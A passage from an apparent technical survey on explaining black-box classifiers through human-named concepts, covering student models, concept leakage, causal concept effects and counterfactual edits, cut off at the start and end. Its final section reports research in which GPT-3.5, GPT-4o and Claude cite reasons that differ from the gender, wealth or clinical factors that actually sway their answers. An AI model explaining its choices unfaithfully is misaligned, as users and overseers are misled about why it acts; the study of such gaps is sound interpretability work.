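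The analyst can detect the error by replacing all of the layer's activations. With a beard, the same man has activations (1, 0, a3), and substituting these leaves the output unchanged. If an edit along one direction changes the output but replacing all the activations doesn't, the edit probably acted through such a pathway.

A concept model trained on labels would be unlikely to pick this direction, because a2 carries no information about beards. The danger is greater when the analyst searches for the direction whose edits change the answer most. Makelov, Lange and Nanda described this problem in language models in 2023 and called it an "interpretability illusion". Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that even sensible explanations can count as illusions under that definition, and they attributed the reported cases to how the directions had been trained and evaluated. Either way, the analyst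 can test a direction on new examples and compare the edit's effect with that of replacing the whole layer.

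## Imitating a black-box network with a student built on concepts

An analyst with only query access can't train a concept model on the target's activations or edit them. One alternative is to train a student model that predicts named concepts from the input and then predicts the target's output from those concepts. The analyst explains the student and treats the explanation as a hypothesis about the target.

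### Training and checking a student

The analyst sends many images to the target and records its scores. The student consists of a concept predictor, which estimates whether each concept is present, and a simple top, which computes a score from those estimates. The analyst trains the concept predictor on human labels and the top on the recorded scores. The analyst doesn't need the correct answers to the task, because a good imitation also copies the target's mistakes. After training, the analyst measures fidelity on new images and reads the explanation from the top, for instance as a list of weights.

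This two-part design comes from *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020). One advantage is that a person can overwrite a concept and see how the answer changes. Overwriting "beard" in a student changes only the student's answer, so the analyst still has to query the target to learn whether it would respond the same way.

The images used to train the student should resemble those the explanation is meant to cover. In *Good Teachers Explain*, Parchami-Araghi, Böhle and colleagues (2024) trained students without concepts to imitate a network that recognises the thousand classes of ImageNet. Students trained on ImageNet pictures gave the same answer as the network for 78.8 percent of test images, compared with 16.7 percent for students trained on photographs of scenes.

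Fidelity figures from different papers are hard to compare because some papers count matching labels, others report correlations, and others subtract the average error in the score from 1. The last method can make a useless student look good. If the target gives 90 percent of inputs a score of 0.05 and the rest 0.55, a student that always returns 0.05 has an average error of 0.05 and a fidelity of 95 percent. An analyst should therefore also report the fidelity of the best constant answer.

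### Body parts and a person detector

In *Towards Black-Box Explainability with Gaussian Discriminant Knowledge Distillation*, Haselhoff, Kronenberger and colleagues (2021) explained a person detector through six concepts: torso, hand, foot, leg, arm and head. They ran the detector on DensePose, a set of photographs with outlined body parts, and cut out every box the detector proposed. This gave them more than 247,000 small images, each with the detector's confidence that it showed a person.

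They trained the concept model separately, on 107,864 other crops. A body part counted as present if it covered at least 5 percent of the crop. They made many crops that showed a single part, because arms and torsos usually appear together. Accuracy ranged from 88.3 percent for hands to 94.6 percent for heads. For each image, the model returns six logits z, the log-odds that each part is present.

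A Gaussian discriminant decoder turns these logits into a probability of "person". For each part, it uses two bell curves, one for the logits in images of people and one for the logits in other images. The contribution of part j is the log likelihood ratio

LLR_j = log [ p(z_j | person) / p(z_j | no person) ].

The log-odds of "person" are the sum of the six log-likelihood ratios plus a constant that reflects how common people are. Suppose the leg logits average 4 in images of people and −4 in other images, with a standard deviation of 4 in both. A logit of 2 then gives a log-likelihood ratio of 1, which supports "person". Adding the ratios is exact only if the parts are independent within each group of images. If arms and torsos tend to appear together, the decoder counts some evidence twice.

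With bell curves taken from the training data, the decoder is a separate classifier that doesn't depend on the detector. To make it imitate the detector, Haselhoff and colleagues added an encoder, a network that looks at the image and predicts new averages and variances for the curves. Training minimises

L = D(p_s ‖ p_t) + α · D(q ‖ p),

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ. The first term compares the student's output p_s with the detector's output p_t. The second compares the encoder's curves q with the training-data curves p. They tried values of α from 0.1 to 1 and chose 0.1, which gave the highest correlation with the detector.

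With α this low, the encoder has a lot of freedom. In the leg example, if the encoder raises both averages by 4, the same logit of 2 gives a ratio of −1, and the leg now counts against "person". The divergence is 0.5 for each curve, which adds only 0.05 to the loss. Haselhoff and colleagues acknowledge that in the worst case the student can "neglect" the concepts and copy the detector. The student is not a strict concept bottleneck, because information from the image can also reach the output through the encoder.

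| | Decoder alone | Student with encoder | Detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation with the detector's confidence | 0.69 | 0.81 | |
| Spearman (rank) correlation with it | 0.51 | 0.64 | |
| Accuracy against the true labels | 92.01% | 94.48% | 95.83% |
| F1 score against the true labels | 64.45% | 68.72% | 76.81% |

The encoder clearly improves the imitation, but a correlation of 0.81 leaves about a third of the variation in the detector's confidence unexplained. The accuracies look better than they are because the paper's precision and recall figures imply that only about 10 percent of the images counted as people, so always answering "no person" would be right about 90 percent of the time. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, shows the gap between student and detector more clearly.

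Haselhoff and colleagues measure how far an explanation departs from the concept training data by comparing the encoder's averages and variances with those of the original curves. The differences are small for most parts but large for feet and legs. In images of people, the foot logits have two peaks, near −9 and 10, presumably because many crops cut off the feet. A single bell curve fits them badly, so the encoder moves the curve's centre from image to image. An analyst can check the shift for each image and distrust the ratio for any part whose curve has moved far.

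They also found that each part's ratio correlated more strongly with the detector's confidence after they added the encoder. For heads, the correlation rose from 0.35 to 0.53. But the ratios add up to the student's log-odds, which training pushes towards the detector's, so the correlations would tend to rise whatever the detector relied on. The paper concludes that the ratios "reveal the inner-workings of our teacher model", but the experiment compares only outputs.

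### Fraud scores and attention weights

A student can also explain targets that aren't neural networks. In *ConceptDistil*, Bento, Moreira and colleagues (2022) wanted to explain fraud scores from LightGBM, which combines many decision trees and has no latent space to probe. They chose not to use a concept bottleneck model because it caught fewer frauds. At a 5 percent false alarm rate, it caught 60.59 percent of frauds, compared with 68.31 percent for LightGBM.

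The six concepts included "suspicious device" and "good customer history". Fraud analysts labelled 2,643 transactions by hand, and models trained on part of these supplied labels for 460,000 more. In the student, a concept model predicts a value ĉ_i between 0 and 1 for each concept. An attention network reads the same transaction and assigns the concepts positive weights α_i that add up to 1. The student's fraud score is

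ŷ = Σ α_i · ĉ_i,

and each product is that concept's contribution.

No contribution in this formula can be negative, which is a serious weakness. Analysts found a good customer history in 27.85 percent of legitimate transactions but only 14.29 percent of fraudulent ones, yet in the explanation this concept can only add to the fraud score. The attention network can also produce many different scores by changing the weights, regardless of what the concepts mean. If two concepts have predictions of 0.9 and 0.1, weights of 0.75 and 0.25 give a score of 0.7, and swapping the weights gives 0.3. Because the attention network takes the whole transaction as input, it can assign whichever weights reproduce the target's score, even if the target used neither concept.

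Bento and colleagues trained both parts together with the loss

L = λ · L_fidelity + (1 − λ) · L_concepts.

A high λ favours imitation and a low one favours accurate concepts. In a test with about 400 models, values near 0.5 gave the best compromises. Joint training can cause what they call task contamination, in which the concept predictions become less accurate because the errors help the student imitate the target. They tried two remedies: blocking the training signal that flows from the attention network back into the concept model, and training the concept model first and then leaving it unchanged.

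| Student | Fidelity to LightGBM | Concept score | Fidelity to a neural network | Concept score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint training | 91.43% | 76.43% | 97.10% | 77.16% |
| Blocked signal | 87.20% | 76.28% | 95.26% | 77.58% |
| Two stages | 88.07% | 78.12% | 94.73% | 78.12% |
| No concepts | 93.31% | | 98.44% | |

The concept score is the chance that the model ranks a transaction with the concept above one without it, so guessing would give 50 percent. It comes from only 506 hand-labelled transactions, so differences of one or two points may be noise. The pattern in fidelity is clearer. The student without concepts imitates both targets best, and joint training comes second. Every student imitates the neural network better than it imitates LightGBM. Bento and colleagues suggest this is because the students are neural networks too. If so, part of a student's fidelity reflects its architecture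 rather than its concepts.

### A causal graph among the concepts

Concepts can also influence one another. Smoking, for example, may affect heart attack risk partly through cholesterol. *DiConStruct* (Moreira, Bono and colleagues, 2024) builds a student around a graph with arrows between concepts and from concepts to the target's score. Experts can draw the graph, or an algorithm can infer it from data.

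For each concept k, a network predicts a value u_k from the input, which stands for whatever the other concepts don't explain. The concept prediction is then

logit(ĉ_k) = b_k + logit(u_k) + Σ_j w_jk · logit(ĉ_j),

where the sum runs over the concepts with an arrow to k. A similar formula without u_k gives the target's score. Training rewards fidelity and accurate concepts, and in some versions it also pushes the values u_k to be independent of one another. Otherwise, some unnamed factor could link the concepts without appearing in the graph.

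Moreira and colleagues find a concept's contribution for one input by setting the concept to present or absent in the student and recomputing the score. They call the difference a total effect. However, they describe keeping the other concept predictions fixed, which would leave out any influence the concept has through them. The effect is also measured within the student, and only querying the target could show whether its score would change.

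The method was tested on the fraud data and on a network that recognises warblers in photographs of birds. The global version uses the same weights w_jk for every input, while the local version uses another network to set them for each input.

| Student | Fidelity, warblers | Fidelity, fraud (neural network) |
|---|---|---|
| Global graph | 94.3% | 96.6% |
| Local graph | 98.8% | 99.3% |
| Concept bottleneck | 93.9% | 96.2% |
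| No concepts | 96.3% | 97.9% |

The local graph looks more faithful than a student with no concept layer because, as Moreira and colleagues acknowledge, the network that sets the graph's weights receives the target's score as an input. This gives the student part of the answer it has to predict, so its fidelity provides almost no evidence about the concepts. The global graph does not get this help, and its small lead over an ordinary bottleneck is within the variation they report.

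The method also requires the named concepts to be complete, meaning that together they fully account for the target's behaviour. Causal discovery can't supply missing concepts, since it only finds relations among the concepts it is given.

### Post-hoc concept bottleneck models as substitutes

A post-hoc concept bottleneck model uses CAVs instead of a separately trained concept network. Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, trained a CAV for each concept on 50 pairs of images. If z is an image's embedding and v_i a CAV, the concept score is

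s_i = z·v_i / ‖v_i‖².

A linear predictor computes the answer from these scores, and its training penalises large weights so that the answer depends on few concepts. When the student imitates a black-box target, z comes from another network, and the predictor learns from the target's answers instead of the true task labels.

How well this works depends on the concepts. With 170 general visual concepts, accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, fell from 70.1 to 52.0 percent. With eight medical concepts, the model ranked malignant skin lesions above benign ones 94.7 percent of the time, compared with 96.3 percent for the original network. Both results compare the model's output with the true labels, so neither measures how closely the model imitates a target network.

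To recover lost accuracy, Yuksekgonul and colleagues offer a hybrid with a second linear predictor that uses the whole embedding. Accuracy on CIFAR-100 rose to 68.0 percent. The concept weights stay the same, but the model's predictions now also depend on information outside the listed concepts. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) describes a similar version and notes that the extra path makes the model less faithful to its bottleneck.

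Editing the weights helped the plain model more than the hybrid. In each of ten tests, one class always appeared with a misleading companion in the training images, such as tables with dogs, but without it in the test images. Removing the companion's weight and rescaling the others raised accuracy by 9.3 points in the plain model but only 5.8 in the hybrid, probably because the hybrid's extra path still carried information about the companion. Yuksekgonul and colleagues warn that even the plain model's weights may not reflect causal effects.

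### A student that names the wrong concept

Suppose the target network outputs "pedestrian" exactly when legs are visible. Of 1,000 test images, 475 show both legs and a head, 475 show neither, 25 show only legs and 25 show only a head. Legs and head are therefore both present or both absent in 95 percent of the images.

A student that uses only the head concept matches the target on 950 of 1,000 images, so its fidelity is 95 percent. But its explanation is wrong, and so is its answer on every image where the two concepts differ. It reports a pedestrian when a head appears above a wall, and it misses a pedestrian whose legs are visible below a van door.

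One might expect a student that can also detect legs to choose them. But legs may be harder to recognise. The concept model of Haselhoff and colleagues was right about legs 89.0 percent of the time and about heads 94.6 percent. If these errors occur at random, a student based on legs has a fidelity of 89.0 percent. A student based on heads matches the target when the head prediction is right and the concepts agree, or when it is wrong and they differ:

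0.946 × 0.95 + 0.054 × 0.05 ≈ 0.901.

The wrong concept therefore produces the higher fidelity. A student that combines both yes-or-no predictions optimally gives the head a log-odds weight of about 2.2 and the legs about 2.1. On the 50 images where the concepts differ, however, the leg student should match the target 89 percent of the time and the head student only 5.4 percent.

### Leakage

A student's concept units can also carry information that their names don't mention. Suppose a jointly trained student has a "head" unit with these values:

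| Image shows | Value of the "head" unit | Target's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Head and legs | 0.95 | pedestrian |
| Head only | 0.55 | no pedestrian |
| Legs only | 0.45 | pedestrian |
| Neither | 0.05 | no pedestrian |

If the analyst counts values above 0.5 as "head", the unit is right every time. But a small decision tree can tell all four cases apart, which raises the student's fidelity to 100 percent, including on the 50 difficult images, while its explanation still refers only to the head. Rounding the unit to 0 or 1 brings fidelity back to 95 percent and reveals the leak.

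*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) measures this with mutual information, which is how much one variable reveals about another. In the example, knowing whether a head is present gives 0.71 bits of information about the target's answer, while the unit's exact value gives a full bit. The paper calls this excess concepts-task leakage. It uses the term interconcept leakage for cases where a unit reveals more about other concepts than its own concept does.

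*Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) demonstrates leakage with artificial data in which the concepts contain no information about the answer. A model that passed on continuous concept scores was still highly accurate. When it had to pass on yes-or-no values instead, its accuracy fell to about 50 percent, as it should with uninformative concepts.

Papers disagree on whether yes-or-no values always prevent leakage. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* defines leakage so that it can't occur if the concept predictor learns independently of the task and then rounds its predictions. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) argues that leakage may remain in any form of representation, and that making the units uncorrelated doesn't fully prevent it. Independent training removes the incentive to hide information in the units,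 but it can't stop a "head" predictor from making errors that happen to depend on legs. Rounding is therefore a useful test, but it doesn't guarantee that there is no leakage.

A more basic problem is that the named concepts may contribute little to a student's performance. In *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) replaced the concept vectors with random directions, which did about as well on CIFAR-100 as the same number of named concepts. If a layer's activations vary along only m directions, m random scores are generally enough to reconstruct them, so the top can use the activations instead of the concepts. These models learned from task labels, but a student that learns from a target's answers could succeed in the same way.

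Schmalwasser and colleagues then tested concept vectors on Elements, the artificial images of coloured and textured shapes. When the vectors came from visually different pictures, such as abstract patterns, the concept predictions were 98 percent accurate on those pictures and 77 percent on Elements. The trained top still classified every test image correctly. When they replaced it with the correct rule for turning true concepts into classes, classification accuracy fell to 21 percent. The trained top had compensated for the faulty concepts, so the fault did not show in the final accuracy.

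Concept labels from other AI models can cause the same problem. When the labels came from Grounding DINO, which finds objects from a written description, the trained top was again nearly perfect, but the correct rule gave the right answer only 4 percent of the time. Flipping a quarter of the true labels at random did little harm, because random errors largely cancel out during training, unlike consistent mistakes such as labelling every stretch of water "boat".

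An analyst explaining a closed target doesn't know the correct rule, so this test works only on a practice target with a known rule, such as the leg detector above. Another check, which needs no concept labels for the task images, is to train a classifier to tell their activations from those of the concept images. The better the classifier separates them, the less the concept predictions can be trusted on the task. In the Elements experiments, this separability correlated above 0.9 with the actual loss of concept accuracy.

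### Do students share their teachers' reasons?

Training a student on another network's outputs is called knowledge distillation, and most people use it to make models smaller and faster. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (2021) shows that a student's predictions can differ greatly from its teacher's even when the student has the capacity to match them perfectly. In one experiment with identical architectures, extra artificial images raised the student's fidelity to the teacher but lowered its accuracy. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) also never reached 100 percent fidelity. For language models, *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found no significant correlation between a student's performance and how closely its reasoning agreed with the teacher's. An analyst therefore can't infer a student's fidelity from its task performance.

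High fidelity on familiar images also doesn't mean that the student relies on the same features as the teacher. Two networks can give identical outputs from different internal representations, and ordinary distillation doesn't directly train the student to use the teacher's. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues tested this with Waterbirds-100, where the training images show waterbirds over water and landbirds over land. Their teacher had been specially trained to use the bird instead of the background.

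When the backgrounds were swapped, students with four different architectures identified the bird correctly in only 20.5 to 27.5 percent of the images, which suggests that most of their answers followed the background. They agreed with the teacher 55.5 to 59.0 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for random guessing. The figures imply that the teacher was wrong on at least 35 percent of the swapped images, so it probably still used the background to some extent.

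Another experiment compared the heatmaps of two teachers trained to locate objects in different ways. For one teacher, 75.7 percent of the heatmap fell inside the object's bounding box, and for the other, 65.0 percent. The figures for their students were 60.1 and 58.9 percent, so ordinary distillation passed on little of the difference.

### Making the explanation harder to get wrong

The most useful test measures fidelity separately for each combination of concepts. For the pedestrian detector, this means collecting images with legs but no head and images with a head but no legs. The analyst needs only concept labels and the target's outputs. If such images are rare, it helps to train one student without the leg concept and another without the head concept, then search a large collection for images on which the two students disagree. These images are the most useful to send to the target.

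The analyst should round the concept values in this test, because a leaking student can otherwise pass it. The analyst can also cover the concept in the image. If a student's "legs" unit stays on after the legs are covered, it is responding to something else. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* describes experiments in which concept bottleneck models still reported concepts that researchers had hidden.

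Fidelity estimates based on a few images are imprecise. If a student matches the target on three of five difficult images, its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 15 to 95 percent. Training several students on different samples of the data also helps. If some give most weight to the head and others to the legs, with similar fidelity, the analyst can't tell from the data which concept the target responds to and should report both.

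Rounding a concept model's predictions discards its uncertainty, which matters when, for example, legs are half hidden. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* keeps some of this uncertainty by running the concept model many times with different units randomly switched off, rounding each prediction, and then averaging the results. In its experiments, this avoided the leakage that came from averaging unrounded scores and improved performance on tasks where uncertainty about the concepts mattered.

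If the provider allows more access, the analyst can also train the student to match the target's explanations. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues add a term to the loss:

L = L_fidelity + λ · (1 − cos(E_t, E_s)),

where E_t and E_s are the heatmaps of teacher and student for the same image. On the swapped Waterbirds images, agreement with the teacher rose to between 64.4 and 68.7 percent. That is a clear improvement but still far from a faithful copy.

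The heatmaps for these students came from Grad-CAM, which needs the teacher's activations and gradients. A provider could compute them without releasing either, and one heatmap per image may be enough. In an ImageNet experiment with 50 images per class and a different kind of heatmap, Parchami-Araghi and colleagues computed the teacher's outputs and heatmaps once and reused them throughout training. Adding the heatmaps raised agreement from 35.7 to 41.7 percent. For the pedestrian detector, heatmaps could help a student choose legs over heads because the two are in different places. They would help much less in deciding whether a face classifier responds to a beard's colour or its shape, since both are in the same place.

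## Changing the concept in the input of a black-box network

An analyst with only query access can also measure a concept's effect without a student model. They send the target network the same portrait with and without a beard and compare the two outputs. Both outputs come from the target itself, so a student's imitation errors can't affect the comparison. For the result to be reliable, the edit has to remove the beard and change nothing else.

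### The causal concept effect

Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, turned this comparison into a definition. If a concept C is either present (1) or absent (0), its causal concept effect on a classifier f is

CaCE = E[f(x) | do(C = 1)] − E[f(x) | do(C = 0)].

E is the average over images, and do(C = 1) means making the concept present without changing anything else. Without the "do", the formula would compare images that happen to show the concept with images that don't. Goyal and colleagues give the example of a bicycle classifier that ignores cars but still gives higher scores to images with cars, because more of them contain bicycles. Editing out the cars would leave its scores unchanged, so the causal concept effect of "car" is zero.

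The effect depends on how the analyst adds the concept to the image or removes it. A classifier may respond differently to a stock picture of a car pasted onto a street than to a car in real traffic. A report on the effect of beards therefore has to include how the analyst removed them. The definition also assumes that one concept can change while the others stay fixed, which fails for mutually exclusive concepts such as "bald" and "blond".

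Opposite effects cancel in the average. If removing the beard lowers the score by 0.3 for half the portraits and raises it by 0.3 for the other half, the causal concept effect is zero. The differences for single portraits are worth reporting too, because they would show the opposite effects.

### What a faulty edit does to the estimate

Suppose a classifier gives each face the score

0.2 + 0.5 · makeup + 0.1 · smile,

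where "makeup" and "smile" are each 1 or 0. Makeup appears on 80 percent of smiling faces and 20 percent of unsmiling ones. The true effect of a smile is 0.1. But smiling faces have an average score of 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.7, and unsmiling faces have an average of 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.3. Comparing the two groups gives 0.4, because it credits the smile with most of the work of the makeup.

Suppose an editing tool removes the smile from the smiling faces, but also removes the makeup from half the faces that have it. After the edit, 40 percent of the faces have makeup and the average score is 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.4. The estimated effect is 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3, still three times the true effect, even though the analyst compared each face only with its own edited version.

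Running a makeup detector on both versions would reveal the fault. If the analyst then keeps only the pairs in which the makeup stayed the same, the estimate is 0.1. The analyst can also get 0.1 without editing, by comparing smiling faces only with unsmiling faces that have the same makeup, which statisticians call matching. Matching corrects only for differences that the analyst has thought of and can recognise, so if smiling people also tend to stand in better light, the analyst needs to match the lighting too.

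### Experiments with known effects

Goyal and colleagues built datasets in which they could compute the true effect of a concept. In the simplest, each image contained one red or green bar. A classifier had to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones, and the concept was colour. They varied how closely colour followed orientation in the training images, trained a classifier on each version, and then recoloured every test image. In another dataset, they pasted the same object into photographs of bathrooms and showers. For hair colour in CelebA portraits, where they couldn't control how the images were made, they used the image-editing network StarGAN as an approximate reference.

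They then estimated the effects as an analyst without this control would have to, by training a conditional variational autoencoder. This network compresses an image into a short code and rebuilds it from the code and a concept label. In one version, the network generates two images from the same random code, one with the concept and one without, and the classifier scores both. In the other, it encodes a real image and rebuilds it with the concept switched, and they compare the classifier's scores for the rebuilt and real images.

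| Images and concept | Share with the concept in each class | Reference effect | Two generated images | Real and generated image | Comparison of groups | TCAV score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bars, red | 60% / 40% | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.76 |
| Bars, red | 99% / 50% | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.04 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| Bars, red | 99% / 1% | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Rooms, pasted object | 60% / 40% | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.23 | 0.72 |
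| Rooms, pasted object | 99% / 1% | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Portraits, blonde hair | 60% / 40% | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.76 |
| Portraits, blonde hair | 99% / 1% | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.75 | 1.00 |

Results from pairs of generated images were close to the reference in every case. Results from pairs of one real and one generated image were much further from it on the bars and the rooms. They were close on the portraits, but the StarGAN reference used there also compared real images with generated ones, so the results and the reference may share an error.

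Comparing groups overstated every effect. TCAV scores can't be judged in the same way, because they depend only on the direction of each change, with 0.5 as the neutral value, so 0.76 is not an estimate of the effect's size. On the bars and the rooms, TCAV never gave a higher score where the true effect was smaller, but it failed at the simpler task of recognising a concept that doesn't matter. In another version of the bars, 90 percent of the horizontal ones were red and 90 percent of the vertical ones were green. The classifier still ignored colour, but the TCAV score was 1.0.

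The image generator may learn to change two concepts together, because it learns from the same biased images as the classifier. Goyal and colleagues suggest two tests of the generator. The first switches the class label itself, which should have a large effect. On a set of coloured digits, the effect was 0.152 out of a possible 0.2. The second switches a meaningless concept, assigned to images by coin toss, which should have no effect. The measured effect was 0.003.

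Failing either test is a clear warning, but the faulty smile edit above could pass both. A concept assigned by coin toss doesn't correlate with makeup, so nothing would lead the generator to change the two together. A stricter test is to build a practice classifier that scores makeup alone and run it on the smile edits. Here the measured effect would be 0.2, all of it because the edit also changes makeup.

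### Removing an object from a photograph

Training a generator for each dataset takes a lot of labelled images. *OCCAM* uses ready-made models instead. Gemma 3, a model that processes both images and text, names the concepts in a picture. SAM 3, a segmentation model that accepts written prompts, outlines each of them, and concepts that it can't find drop out. LaMa, an inpainting model, deletes one outlined region at a time and fills the gap with plausible surroundings. The classifier then scores the original x and the edited picture x′, and the concept's contribution is

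f_c(x) − f_c(x′),

where c is the class that the classifier chose for the original.

*OCCAM* proposes its own concepts, so it isn't a supervised method as it stands. But its removal step works the same way when an analyst names the concept. An analyst interested in beards can skip Gemma 3, give SAM 3 the word "beard", and run the remaining steps as usual. Tokas and colleagues also start from a concept the analyst names, but they hide it under a blur or another simple fill.

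*OCCAM* compares this with a white-box method, Kuroki and Yamasaki's *CE-FAM* (2025), which maps activations from several layers into CLIP's latent space and uses gradients to locate each concept in the image. *OCCAM* applies the same removal procedure to the regions each method finds and measures how far the classifier's confidence falls. The comparison covers 15,380 Broden images for each of three target networks.

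| Target network | Measure | *CE-FAM* | *OCCAM* |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Average drop in confidence | 44.18% | 47.19% |
| ResNet-50 | Largest drop per image | 84.14% | 93.89% |
| ResNet-50 | Largest change in log-odds per image | 3.37 | 4.57 |
| ResNet-18 | Average drop in confidence | 49.12% | 51.82% |
| ResNet-18 | Largest drop per image | 87.78% | 95.93% |
| ResNet-18 | Largest change in log-odds per image | 4.80 | 6.56 |
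| ViT-B/16 | Average drop in confidence | 46.20% | 49.66% |
| ViT-B/16 | Largest drop per image | 87.04% | 96.24% |
| ViT-B/16 | Largest change in log-odds per image | 5.08 | 6.76 |

*OCCAM* also produced usable regions for 99.6 percent of the images, compared with 82.0 percent for *CE-FAM*. So a method with access only to a classifier's outputs can find regions that are at least as important to the classifier's predictions as those found by *CE-FAM*.

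The numbers don't show that *OCCAM*'s explanations are more accurate. The test favors whichever method deletes more of the evidence the classifier uses, and deleting the whole object nearly always does that. The table doesn't adjust the drops in confidence for the size of the deleted region, and a method that tries more regions per image has more chances to get a large maximum drop. The average also counts a rise in confidence as a drop of zero, so random rises and falls don't cancel out. *OCCAM* does adjust for size when it ranks concepts in a separate experiment on image-text classifiers.

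Region size also affects how to interpret the results for a whole class. For macaws, *OCCAM* found very large average drops for "parrot", "avian", "tropical bird", "macaw" and "plumage", and very small ones for "beak" and "eye". A language model's summary of these results suggested that the classifier doesn't rely mainly on the beak and eye. But the first four names probably refer to the same region, the entire bird. Deleting only the beak leaves plenty of other evidence for a macaw, so the drop could be small even if the classifier uses beaks when they are visible.

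### Rewriting a text

In text, the edited input is a new version of the same passage. Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals*, asked ChatGPT to rewrite restaurant reviews. Given a review that praised the lobster and the decor but complained about a rude waiter, ChatGPT had to make the opinion of the service positive and keep the opinions of the food and decor. A version that left out the decor would be a faulty edit, like the smile edit that removed makeup.

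They tested the rewrites on five models that predict a review's star rating, using CEBaB, a benchmark that includes human-written edits. The error in this table is the distance between each method's estimated effect and the effect measured with the human edit, averaged over three distance measures and 24 kinds of change.

| Source of the comparison text | Error with one text | Error with ten texts averaged |
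|---|---|---|
| Small language model trained on human edits | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| ChatGPT, shown three examples | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| ChatGPT, shown none | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Best matching method | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| Random review with the desired concept value | 0.66 | 0.54 |

The matching method searches existing reviews for one that describes good service but otherwise resembles the original. It is up to a thousand times faster than generating text but depends on what the collection contains. When Gat and colleagues added the human edits to the collection, the method's error with one text fell to 0.09. Averaging over ten texts improved every method and is easy to do if the extra queries are possible.

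They also prove that, on average, explanations based on approximate counterfactuals always rank concepts in the order of their true effects, while methods that only use patterns in observed data can't guarantee this. The proof assumes that the edited texts get the same average prediction as perfect edits would. The faulty smile edit doesn't meet this condition. It gives the smile an estimated effect of 0.3 when the true effect is 0.1, so the smile ranks above a concept with a true effect of 0.2.

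Before writing an edit, the analyst has to decide what should stay fixed. Gat and colleagues describe a classifier that suggests a diagnosis from the symptoms a patient reports to an online doctor. If the analyst wants to measure the effect of "cough", the edit should leave a lost sense of taste unchanged, because it can have the same cause as the cough. A severe cough can itself cause a sore throat, so whether the edit should also remove the sore throat depends on whether the analyst wants the total effect of the cough or only its direct effect. In either case, the analyst needs a causal graph of the symptoms, which cannot be obtained by querying the classifier.

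Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERTy*, point out that even human edits are only approximations, because nobody knows how a reviewer would have written the review if the service had been better. They therefore generate their own texts. Formulas with random noise set the value of each concept, and a language model uses these values to write a text, such as a CV. To get the counterfactual, they change one concept, recalculate the concepts that depend on it with the same noise, and have the language model write the text again. This gives an exact reference, but only for artificial texts.

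On these texts, matching performed best overall, provided that it measured similarity with a model trained on the same dataset. So rewriting, which beat matching on the restaurant reviews, doesn't always do better. Toker and colleagues also found that some language models, such as GPT-4o, hardly reacted to changes in demographic concepts, possibly because their developers had trained them not to.

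### Checking a language model's reasons against its behaviour

Editing a language model's input can test the model's explanations of its own answers. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5 which of two candidates was better qualified as a nurse, a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman. It chose the woman in 74 of 100 trials. When they swapped the genders and changed nothing else, it chose the older candidate, now a woman, 70 percent of the time. Its explanations cited age, skills and traits, but never gender.

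Their method needs only sampled answers, so it works through an ordinary interface. A second language model, GPT-4o, lists the concepts in a question and writes new versions in which one concept is missing or different. The target answers each version 50 times. The effect of a concept is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the answers to the new version and the answers to the original,

Σ p_new(y) · log [ p_new(y) / p_old(y) ],

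where the sum runs over the possible answers y. If there are several new versions, they average the result. In the nurse example, the share of answers for the older candidate rises from 0.26 to 0.70, which gives 0.70 · log(0.70/0.26) + 0.30 · log(0.30/0.74) ≈ 0.42 with natural logarithms.

GPT-4o also judges how often the target's explanations present each concept as a reason. The faithfulness score is the correlation, across the concepts in a question, between each concept's effect on the answer and how often the explanations cite it. Matton and colleagues applied this method to 30 questions designed to reveal social bias and 30 from medical licensing exams. The ranges are 90 percent credible intervals.

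| Target | Social questions | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 (0.42 to 1.00) | 0.50 (0.18 to 0.77) |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 (0.24 to 0.86) | 0.34 (0.05 to 0.65) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 (0.28 to 0.91) | 0.30 (0.01 to 0.59) |

The intervals overlap so much that the order of the models is uncertain, and all three date from 2024 or earlier. The individual cases are more informative. In one question, a rich man checks an oven, a low-income man asks for help with measurements, and the model has to say who is generally incompetent. All three models almost always answered "undetermined". The two GPT models explained that the question was ambiguous, yet they often chose the man who asked for help when the edit removed any mention of the men's wealth. For GPT-4o, wealth had an effect of 0.64, but the model never cited wealth in its explanations. Matton and colleagues attribute the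 pattern to safety training that makes models cautious when a question mentions social identity.

The case also shows that removing a concept and replacing it measure different effects. If a model becomes cautious whenever a question mentions wealth, swapping which man is rich may not change its answer, and only removing the information about wealth would reveal the effect. An audit that only swaps names or genders can miss such an effect.

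A medical example shows a similar gap. One patient's mental status on arrival had the largest effect of any concept on Claude's answer, at 0.32, but Claude's explanations never mentioned it. They always mentioned her vital signs, which had an effect of 0.07.

### Outside models as supervision

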